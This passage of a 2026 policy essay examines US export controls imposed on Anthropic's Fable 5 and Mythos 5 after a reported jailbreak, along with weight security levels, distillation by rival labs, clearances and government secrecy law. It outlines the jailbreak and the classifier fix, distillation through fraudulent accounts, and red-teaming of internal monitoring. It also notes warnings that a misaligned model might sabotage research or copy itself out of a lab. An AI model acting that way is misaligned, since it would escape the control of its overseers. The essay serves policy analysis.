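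The department could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through its replies. In a process called distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. This is a persuasive reading of the regulations, but it does less to answer the security concern, because reconstructing source code is slow and difficult, whereas Anthropic says its rivals are already distilling its models.

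In January 2026 the House passed a bill to close this gap, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. It was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power, though courts are often reluctant to infer much about an existing law from a bill that has not passed. If the bill became law, the department would no longer need to show that remote use is a release, but it would still have to show that the model is a controlled item.

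Rozenshtein also raised the possibility that the model's answers are exports. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user working instructions for a cyberattack, that text might be information necessary to use controlled hacking software, and the company would plainly have released it. Most answers contain no such instructions, so on this theory a ban on all foreign use would make sense only as a precaution, if the safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter never mentioned particular outputs, and that an answer the model has not yet written is at most potential access.

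Anthropic might also have argued that its models fell under the regulations' exemption for widely disseminated software, a defence the essay calls plausible. The exemption would apply more easily to a public chatbot than to a secret file of weights. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, also saw a free-speech problem, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. He told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

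Rozenshtein was more generous and called the legal framework "facially plausible", meaning it looked valid before anyone examined the details. He wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to infer which laws it cited. The Harvard essay, written after the text was public, described the legal backing as "novel and uncertain". Despite the different wording, both express doubt that remote use is an export. The department had a reasonable argument for controlling the weights but a much weaker one for cutting off customers, which was Lutnick's aim.

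### How dangerous was the flaw?

The administration described the jailbreak as a serious threat. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed that it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company, according to a Politico report cited in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A US official later told Axios that the government had also run its own tests.

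Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It said that in the demonstration the company had reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It also said that testers inside and outside government had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic claimed that the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5.

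Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), acknowledging that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Its first statement had not mentioned this. But every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own, much less capable Haiku 4.5. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter arguing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken useful tools away from defenders.

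Anthropic has the better public evidence about the jailbreak that Amazon reported. It named the models it tested. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the technical details of Amazon's claims were still unclear in late July, as was whether any third party had checked them. But Anthropic was testing its own product in the middle of a dispute, and its tests indicated only that this technique gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere. The larger danger for the government was that a variation on the technique would reach the much stronger hacking abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5, and the tests could not rule that out.

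Reports also differ on how the government's specialists judged the safeguards. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, CAISI (the federal testing centre) and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and asked for more. But Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI thought highly of the protections that the government had cited as a reason to remove the model.

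Critics also asked why only Anthropic received a letter. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that a genuine security rule would also have applied to GPT-5.5, since the same technique worked on it. Anthropic's earlier fight with the Pentagon strengthened the suspicion of revenge, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order. The White House said the two disputes were unrelated. The known facts fit a hurried reaction to Amazon's warning at least as well as a planned punishment, although the previous months' quarrels probably made officials less willing to wait.

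### What the order left running

The letter led to the withdrawal of both models and a partial ban on their internal use, but it fell well short of halting development. It did not restrict training, so Anthropic could go on developing a successor. Employees who were citizens or permanent residents could lawfully keep using both models, and the company's other models stayed on sale.

The internal ban applied to foreign employees, including engineers who had worked in the United States for years on temporary visas. Rozenshtein warned that it might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw, and that controls like these would eventually make it hard for American labs to recruit abroad.

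Controls based on nationality are also easy to get around. The R Street Institute noted that nothing in the order would have stopped an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner. Anthropic prevented this by cutting everyone off, but it did so only because it could not block foreigners alone. A lab that checked its customers' passports could have kept serving Americans under the same letter, and Lutnick would have needed a different power to take the models offline.

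### How the models came back

By the weekend Anthropic had sent technical staff to Washington. Tom Brown, one of its founders, went line by line through the models' behaviour under stress with government specialists. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests and blocks them. Anthropic's figures showed that in more than 99% of cases it stopped the technique Amazon had reported, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

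On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the controls. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and Lutnick could change it at any time. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place for four more days. During that time, Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which was designed for the public.

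Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In his letter, he based the decision on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on the release of current and future models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

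Anthropic published its own commitments the same day. It promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, assign staff to help test them, and supply computing power for government research. Executive Order 14409 had only invited developers to offer early access. The controls thus increased the government's influence over Anthropic's future releases, even though they were no longer in force. Bove observed that the threat of another shutdown could also complicate the company's plan to sell shares to the public.

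Lifting the controls also ended the one lawsuit that might have tested them in court. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, sued Lutnick and the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, so the letter would have barred them from Fable 5 even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

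In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, Legion argued that no statute authorised the directive. It cited IEEPA's exception for informational materials and the argument from the tariff case that such a power needs clear authorisation from Congress. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims after the controls ended. Anthropic had complied with the order and negotiated, so the case closed without a ruling on whether a foreigner's use of an American model is an export.

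## How could the government protect a project from spies and thieves?

A frontier AI project needs protection against theft besides export controls, because spies who copy a model's weights will ignore licensing rules. The company is responsible for much of this protection, since it runs the computers and employs the staff. But its most dangerous attackers are foreign states, and some defences against them need information or legal powers that only a government has.

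### What there is to steal

A thief who has a model's weights can run the model and train away its developer's safeguards. But a frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, which makes them hard to move unnoticed. Defenders can exploit this by physically limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A connection limited to one megabit per second can carry about 40 pages of plain text every second, but would need six months to carry two terabytes.

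Such a limit does not protect training methods, because a valuable idea may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for RAND, estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who stole two years' worth of improvements could match a model using an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need. The experts they consulted worried most about human intelligence, which includes bribing or blackmailing employees, planting a job applicant and getting a researcher to talk.

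A rival can also copy a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers, a technique called distillation. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI had created 24,000 fraudulent accounts and held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough that no single account has to look suspicious. Guards and background checks can't prevent this copying, because the attacker poses as a customer.

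### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual standard for these defences. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from phishing to armed break-ins, and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker than the last.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What they can spend on one operation | Some of the defences |
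|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or an employee's own access | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
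| SL4 | Leading state services in their routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

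The most capable states can carry out operations of the fourth class more than 100 times a year, but only a handful of the fifth class. Whether a lab needs SL5 therefore depends on whether a foreign state would make the lab one of its few top targets. A lab close to automating AI research would probably be one of those targets.

Even a system that met SL5 could only "plausibly" stop most top-priority state operations, and in 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach that level. The experts it interviewed disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, and others considered that limit unnecessary or unworkable.

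### How close are the labs, and what would the top level cost?

In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the nonprofit SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3 (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). In June 2026 the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3. Both estimates are informed judgements, not audits. The essay also lists recent lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026 a badly configured website system revealed the existence of Mythos early, and the company accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April unauthorised users reached a preview of Mythos through a contractor's access. No weights were stolen in these incidents, but they didn't require the resources of a state.

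Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once models can automate the work of top research teams. The company does not promise to reach that level alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic fears falling behind competitors that spend less on safety. It commits instead to experimental security research and to comprehensive logs of AI development, which AI systems will search for suspicious behaviour by employees or other models. A company pays the full cost of its security while much of the benefit goes to the public, which is an argument for government involvement.

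The SL5 Task Force has drafted a standard for SL5, the top security level, with advice from security staff at the leading labs. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a lab would develop and use its strongest models on a network with no outside connection. It would keep the weights in an even more isolated part of that network, inside a single building, and move large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted disks. According to the draft, these rules could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The standard also calls for AI chips with security features that current chips lack and that take years to design. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the present course, labs will automate AI research before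 they reach SL5.

Running a finished model securely is easier than developing one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that a data centre for running models at SL5 could be built today with proven technology. It would have fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response. Researchers who change their code every day could hardly work under those conditions.

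Public figures give only a rough idea of the cost. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for an extra $2 billion for cyber and physical defences at American AI data centres by 2030, but that is not an estimate for SL5. Delay could cost more than equipment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs its owner more than $500 million over the life of the site. If special construction delayed four such sites by a year, their owners would lose more than $2 billion in total.

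### Warnings, testing and the April memorandum

A company can see attacks on its own network, but it can't intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages. A US intelligence agency might learn that a foreign service has approached an employee or tampered with a supplier's equipment, and warn the company. The FBI can then investigate with search warrants and court-approved surveillance, whereas an employer can do little more than monitor its own systems and dismiss people.

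The White House promised to share some of this intelligence in a memorandum of 23 April 2026 on the copying of American models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, addressed it to the heads of departments and agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) reports that he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation through proxy accounts and jailbreaks. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the copies lack the full abilities of the originals. But the copies can match the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and their makers can strip out the safeguards.

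Besides sharing intelligence, the government promised to promote information-sharing among developers, help them detect copying and look for ways to hold those responsible accountable (Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026)). The think tank IAPS objected that the memorandum needed specific means of accountability and a policy on the culprits' access to advanced chips (IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026)). A House committee had advanced a bill a day earlier that would go further by requiring the government to assess such attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and by authorising sanctions against them (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026)).

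The intelligence agencies could also test a lab's defences. The NSA's existing role under Executive Order 14409 is to judge how dangerous a model's cyber abilities are, which reveals little about how well the developer guards the weights. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal by Sella Nevo published by the think tank IFP, proposes that the NSA and the civilian cyber agency CISA improve methods for auditing software and pass them on, because a leading lab may depend on billions of lines of code. Nevo also led RAND's 2024 study, so the proposal is not independent support for that study's conclusions. The NSA is unusually good at finding unknown flaws, but it uses some of them for its own spying and so has a reason not to reveal everything it finds.

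### Background checks and guarded sites

The SL5 draft asks companies to sort their jobs into five levels of sensitivity. All staff would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the government's clearance form. People in the most sensitive jobs would also be interviewed, rescreened every 13 months and restricted in the work they could do after leaving. At least two of them would have to be present whenever anyone entered the most protected areas. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest vetting a private company can manage, but they doubt that it is enough to stop a major state. A company can use only records that private employers may lawfully check, while government investigators can also check intelligence files.

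A company's staff can get security clearances only if a government agency sponsors them, normally because a contract involves classified information. Clearances are generally open only to US citizens, with limited exceptions for foreigners who have rare skills. This makes them stricter than export controls, which treat permanent residents like citizens. Thiergart warned in 2025 that the clearance process was too slow for the AI industry and that labs had an extremely high proportion of foreign technical staff, some of them irreplaceable. She based this on informal contact with the companies and had no industry-wide count.

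A clearance does not prove that someone is trustworthy. RAND's 2024 study pointed to severe breaches at several US intelligence agencies, where vetting is routine. Vetting also covers only human insiders. The SL5 draft warns that a misaligned model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the lab, but it leaves specific defences against this to later versions of the draft.

The government also has long experience with guarded sites. The SL5 draft borrows interlocking doors and shielding against leaks of radio signals from the government's rules for rooms that hold top-secret material. A private company can build such rooms, but only the government can approve them for classified work, and only the government could defend them against the military attack at the far end of RAND's list. For the most sensitive methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' top level adds on-site living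 quarters, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work. Experts with an intelligence background mostly considered the strictest physical protections essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Thiergart thought it would be extremely hard to persuade the best engineers to move to a data centre in the desert.

### Prosecution and the Justice Department's task force

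Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison, and ordinary commercial theft carries up to 10. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, so careless security can weaken a prosecution as well as make theft easier. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of both crimes. According to Thiergart, he had taken more than 500 documents about chip design.

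The threat of prison may deter an employee in California, but it is less likely to deter an intelligence officer in Beijing, whom American police cannot arrest. Distillation is also harder to prosecute under the Act, because the company itself sends the answers to the attacker. Prosecutors might have a better case over the fake accounts, which could amount to fraud.

On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in a press release that the task force would ensure that critical AI technologies "are not manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*). Its members come from the FBI, the National Security Division and other parts of the department, and it works with the White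 House's Super Intelligence Force.

The memorandum that created the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, dated 13 October, mainly concerns organisation. The task force will sort out overlapping investigations, recommend priorities and write guidance for prosecutors. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they bring charges or settle an AI case, except in an emergency, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The memorandum creates no new crime, and its stated concern is the "misuse" of AI by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, which is broader than the theft of models. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) concluded that the task force's impact "remains to be seen".

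The new body also took over the staff and open matters of a January 2026 task force whose job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department memorandum behind the task force, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), criticized the patchwork of such laws. The same officials may therefore be both pursuing spies and suing states that regulate AI companies.

### What clearances would do to a lab of 1,000 researchers

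Suppose that a lab with 1,000 researchers takes on classified work and requires a clearance for every research job. The following figures are assumptions chosen for illustration:

- 400 of the researchers (40%) are foreign nationals, including permanent residents, and none gets an exception.
- Of the 600 citizens, 10% refuse to apply, and the government rejects 5% of those who do.
- Each decision takes eight months.
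- The lab divides the cleared staff into five equal compartments that may not share their work. This reduces each person's output by 20%.
- Everyone could previously see a new model's test results. Now only the compartment that tests the model can.

Of the 540 citizens who apply, 513 get a clearance. The lab could instead require clearances only for the 50 people who handle the weights directly, and let everyone else use the model through software that prevents copying. We assume that under this narrower plan, 30 researchers leave and the rest produce 5% less.

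| | Before | Clearances for all | Clearances for 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 513 | 970 |
| Output per researcher | 100% | 80% | 95% |
| Total research output | 100% | 41% | 92% |
| People who can see the test results | 1,000 | about 103 | 970 |

If everyone needed a clearance, a year's work would take almost two and a half years. Barring uncleared staff from the first day would stop research for eight months, so the lab would probably let them work under supervision and accept weaker protection in the meantime. If the lab hired 20 people a month, and they faced the same wait and rejection rate, replacing the 487 lost researchers would take nearly three years. The people who left would take their knowledge with them, and experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study thought even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees.

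Fewer people would be able to notice a danger. Suppose each person who sees the test results has an independent 1% chance of recognising a subtle warning sign and reporting it. With 1,000 people, at least one will almost certainly report it, but with 103 the chance falls to 64%. The remaining people are specialists, though, and may be better at spotting problems. If each has a 3% chance, the overall chance rises to about 96%. But colleagues in one small team are not really independent, since they may share the same blind spots or all fear the same manager.

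How much the lab slows down depends heavily on the share of foreign staff and on how much of the research AI models do. If models do most of it, losing half the researchers slows the lab less than the table indicates, but leaves fewer people to check the models' work. The narrower plan avoids most of these losses, but it protects only the weights, and hundreds of uncleared people would still know the training methods.

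### Security against speed and scrutiny

The main argument for tighter security is that theft undoes other precautions. A developer can test a model for months and restrict who may use it, but someone who steals the weights can ignore all of this. A country that loses its lead to theft also has less time to slow down when a model looks dangerous.

Few people deny that the upper security levels are burdensome. In Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study, the experts who stressed either the need for strong security or its burden mostly accepted both, but they disagreed about whether a given secret was worth the disruption. The lower levels are much easier to justify because they are largely good practice and slow research very little. Strict control of the weights also looks worthwhile, since few people need to copy them. Requiring security clearances for a whole lab is much harder to defend,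 because it would drive out many of the researchers, who would take with them the knowledge the clearances are meant to protect.

Tighter security would also make outside checks harder. David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, would need a clearance or a constant escort to do the same in a classified lab. Anthropic promises outside review of its risk reports, but reviewers without access would have to rely on what the company chose to show them.

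Some security measures also work against employees who want to warn the public. The fourth security level in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues includes company review of publications, rules on social media and "canary traps", in which an employer gives people slightly different false information to find out who passes it on. These traps work equally well against spies and against employees who tell a journalist about a failed safety test. The study also lists whistleblower protection among the basic measures of its second level, so its approach leaves room for people to report problems internally. But in a lab that depends on clearances, anyone who speaks up must also consider that the executive can withdraw theirs.

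## How much about a project could legally be kept secret?

An AI company can keep most of its project secret without help from the government. No general law requires it to publish its training methods, its test results or even the existence of a model that only its staff use. State safety laws and the rules for publicly traded companies require some disclosures, but trade-secret law and employment contracts protect most of the rest. Government secrecy law matters when officials want to hide what they themselves know about a project, or to stop a company, an employee or an outside researcher from publishing something.

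### How information becomes classified

Presidents have set most of the rules for classification by executive order. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials to whom they delegate the power may classify information. They may do so only if the government owns or controls the information, or if someone produced it for the government. The information must also concern a listed subject, such as weapons, intelligence work or technology related to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The label is "confidential" for ordinary damage, "secret" for serious damage and "top secret" for exceptionally grave damage.

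The condition about ownership and control protects private research. If a researcher at an independent company finds a better way to train a model, an official can't classify the discovery merely because it would help China. President Carter's 1978 order explicitly barred officials from classifying private research unless it drew on classified information or the government acquired a property interest in it (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*). The 2009 order has no such sentence, but its condition about ownership and control has much the same effect.

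A government contract changes what can be kept secret, because the contractor's staff are then producing information for the government. The contract specifies what is classified, and the company agrees to protect it. Research grants can impose milder restrictions. In December 1980 the National Science Foundation funded the cryptographer Leonard Adleman on condition that he report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to this wording and negotiated different terms for Adleman's colleague Ronald Rivest, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

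Classified information is harder to separate from private information when the government tests a company's model. The NSA can classify its own report on the model, while the weights and the company's own test results remain private. But if cleared employees read the NSA's report and the company later publishes a similar finding, the company might struggle to prove that it had not drawn on the report.

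The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to prevent embarrassment. It also forbids them to classify basic research that has no clear connection with national security. However, the executive branch largely enforces these limits itself, and people who can't read a document can seldom show that officials classified it for an improper reason.

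Even people with the right clearance may read classified information only if they need it for their work. A special access programme restricts access further. The director of national intelligence and the heads of a few departments, including the Pentagon, can create one if they find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules would not protect it. They admit people individually and try to keep the number small. The Pentagon does not acknowledge that some of its programmes exist. If it placed a contract for an AI model in such a programme, most of the contractor's cleared employees might not know about it.

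The Manhattan Project used similar methods. According to the House committee, only about 20 officials had formal access to information from every part of the project, and most members of Congress knew nothing of it. The project had huge plants and laboratories in a dozen states, yet most Americans had never heard of it before the attack on Hiroshima. An AI project might be easier to hide, since it could share a data centre with ordinary commercial work.

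But a halt in publishing can itself reveal a secret project. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. The same clue would be less useful today, because AI companies already withhold much of their best research for commercial reasons.

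### Nuclear secrets and the gap for other research

The Atomic Energy Act is one of two statutes that can make private work secret. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, from December 1945, would have restricted only technical details and let scientists share basic findings. After news of Soviet spying on the American and Canadian atomic projects, his committee dropped this distinction and created a category called "restricted data". It covers all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, or using such material to generate power, unless the government has released the data. This information is secret even if no official has examined or stamped it, so people call it "born classified".

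If an AI model worked out unreleased details of a nuclear bomb design, its answer would arguably be restricted data, even if the model had learned only from public sources. A better training method or a report on a model's hacking skills would not be restricted data. The president can't extend the category to AI by order, because Congress defined it by statute.

The NSA faced this gap in the 1970s, when academics began to publish strong encryption methods. A lawyer at Stanford University advised the cryptographer Martin Hellman that publishing his research would not in itself break federal law. According to Stanford magazine, neither the executive order on classification nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to forbid it. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, told the journal *Science* in 1978 that the government could not classify private research beyond what the patent and export laws allowed,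 and indicated that he would like powers similar to those in the Atomic Energy Act.

Congress did not give the NSA the power to require review of cryptography papers, so a group of academics and the agency's general counsel worked out a voluntary scheme. Researchers could send the NSA their papers for review before publication. By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the process. The NSA saw a security problem in only two, and it settled both with the authors. The agency was still uneasy, because one "blockbuster" paper that nobody submitted could do serious damage. Wallerstein cautioned that cryptography was an unusual case, with a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year. AI is a far larger field.

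One member of the group, George Davida of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, voted against the scheme. He feared voluntary review would be a step towards compulsory review, and he had already experienced compulsory secrecy himself.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

In October 1977 a foundation linked to Davida's university applied for a patent on an encryption device he had invented. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the device secret under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the other statute that covers private work.

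Under this Act, Patent Office staff compare each application with a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to the defence agencies. If an agency head concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. The order blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. It lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed any number of times. Anyone who wilfully breaks it risks a fine of $10,000 and two years in prison. The inventor may ask for compensation, although the House committee called that right "more illusory than real". The current list of sensitive subjects is classified, so inventors can't check it before they apply.

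Davida's order gave neither a justification nor an end date. After protests and press coverage, the government withdrew it in June 1978. Inman later called it a bureaucratic error. Middle managers at the NSA had decided to request it, although the material had already appeared in print. In *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, which is apparently about this order, Bremer (1978) explained that the applicants had not used the formal procedure for challenging it, and credited its withdrawal to approaches by the university's administration.

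The formal remedies against secrecy orders have a poor record. The House committee found in 1980 that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. Three appeals by inventors had reached the Commerce Department since 1958, and each time the government lifted the order before deciding the appeal. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes a similar outcome in 2015. The inventors of a defence against heat-seeking missiles argued that a secrecy order had violated their right to free speech, but the court refused to hear the argument because the Air Force had already lifted the order. An inventor who obeys an order until it ends may therefore lose the chance to challenge it.

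Most secrecy orders affect the government's own inventions or those of its contractors. Steven Aftergood's table of Patent Office figures, *Invention Secrecy Activity*, lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of September 2024. The government had issued 356 of them in the preceding year, mostly at the request of the Navy and the Air Force, up from 125 the year before. None of the new orders applied to a private inventor. *Your patent sucks*, by the patent lawyer Hansen (2026), gives a more recent total of 6,543 and counts 18 new orders on private inventors in the year to September 2025.

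An AI company can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. Inman said a secrecy order would have been out of the question if Davida had published in an academic journal instead. A patent application must explain an invention well enough for others to reproduce it, so a lab that wants to hide a training method from its rivals has a commercial reason not to apply. The Act is therefore more likely to apply to a new chip or security device than to the methods behind a frontier model.

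### Can the government forbid publication?

A ban imposed before something is published is called a prior restraint. American courts treat it with more suspicion than punishment after publication, because it keeps the public from ever seeing the material. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court accepted that some prior restraints could be allowed, such as a wartime ban on printing the sailing dates of troopships.

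The leading case concerns the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. The *New York Times* began to publish extracts in June 1971, followed by the *Washington Post*. The Nixon administration obtained temporary court orders to stop them, but the Supreme Court ruled against it on 30 June by six votes to three. The brief joint opinion held that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying a restraint, so the documents' classified status was not enough on its own to stop publication. Each justice also wrote separately. Potter Stewart's test, now the best known, requires that disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people. Several justices also considered it important that Congress had not authorised such bans.

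The government did better in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article nevertheless contained restricted data, and on 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren banned its publication. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers, which were about past events, from technical information that might help another country build a hydrogen bomb. He could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly allows injunctions.

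The ban lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article. No higher court ruled on whether Warren had been right, so the decision is a weak precedent. But it shows that a judge may prefer a temporary ban when a mistake could be catastrophic. The magazine and its co-defendants had to pay about $250,000 in legal costs, according to the House committee.

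The statute that Warren relied on would not support an order against publishing AI research. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that Congress could pass a law to classify such research and that this would be a sound way to restrict dangerous AI. But they expect courts to treat the resulting bans as prior restraints and to demand proof of a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

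Mark and Scher also expect the constitution to protect some parts of a project more than others. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a mathematician challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. Federal judges in California found that source code, which programmers write and read, can be protected speech, but the case ended without a binding ruling from a higher court. Mark and Scher infer that the constitution probably protects training algorithms, which researchers discuss with one another, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. If so, a ban on releasing weights would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing a paper.

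The content of the paper would matter too. Instructions for attacking a power grid through an unrepaired flaw could cause harm within hours. A more efficient training method might eventually be more dangerous, but a rival would still need chips, data and months of work to use it, so the threat would be hard to call immediate. The government could reply that a hydrogen bomb also takes years to build and that Warren granted his injunction anyway. The government's case would be weakest if it tried to ban publication of the results of a failed safety test, unless the results also explained how to misuse the model.

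The government can avoid most of these problems if the speaker consents to the restriction. People who get access to certain classified information agree to submit their later writings for review, and the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer in 1980. A president who wants an AI company to stay silent would therefore find it easier to get the company to agree than to obtain a ban. The rule against prior restraint protects people who want to speak, but it doesn't give the public a right to information that a company and the government both want to hide.

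### What the executive kept secret in 2026

The executive branch's main acts of secrecy over AI in 2026 needed no prior restraint, because officials were withholding the government's own documents. Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, lets agencies share assessments from the NSA's classified cyber test with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but gives neither group a right to see them.

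The order does not require the voluntary review framework to be classified. *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* (Semafor) cited a White House official who said the framework was finished by the 1 August deadline. Three days later, officials discussed it in Washington with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only companies taking part in the reviews would learn the details. A small developer that had not been at the meeting would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

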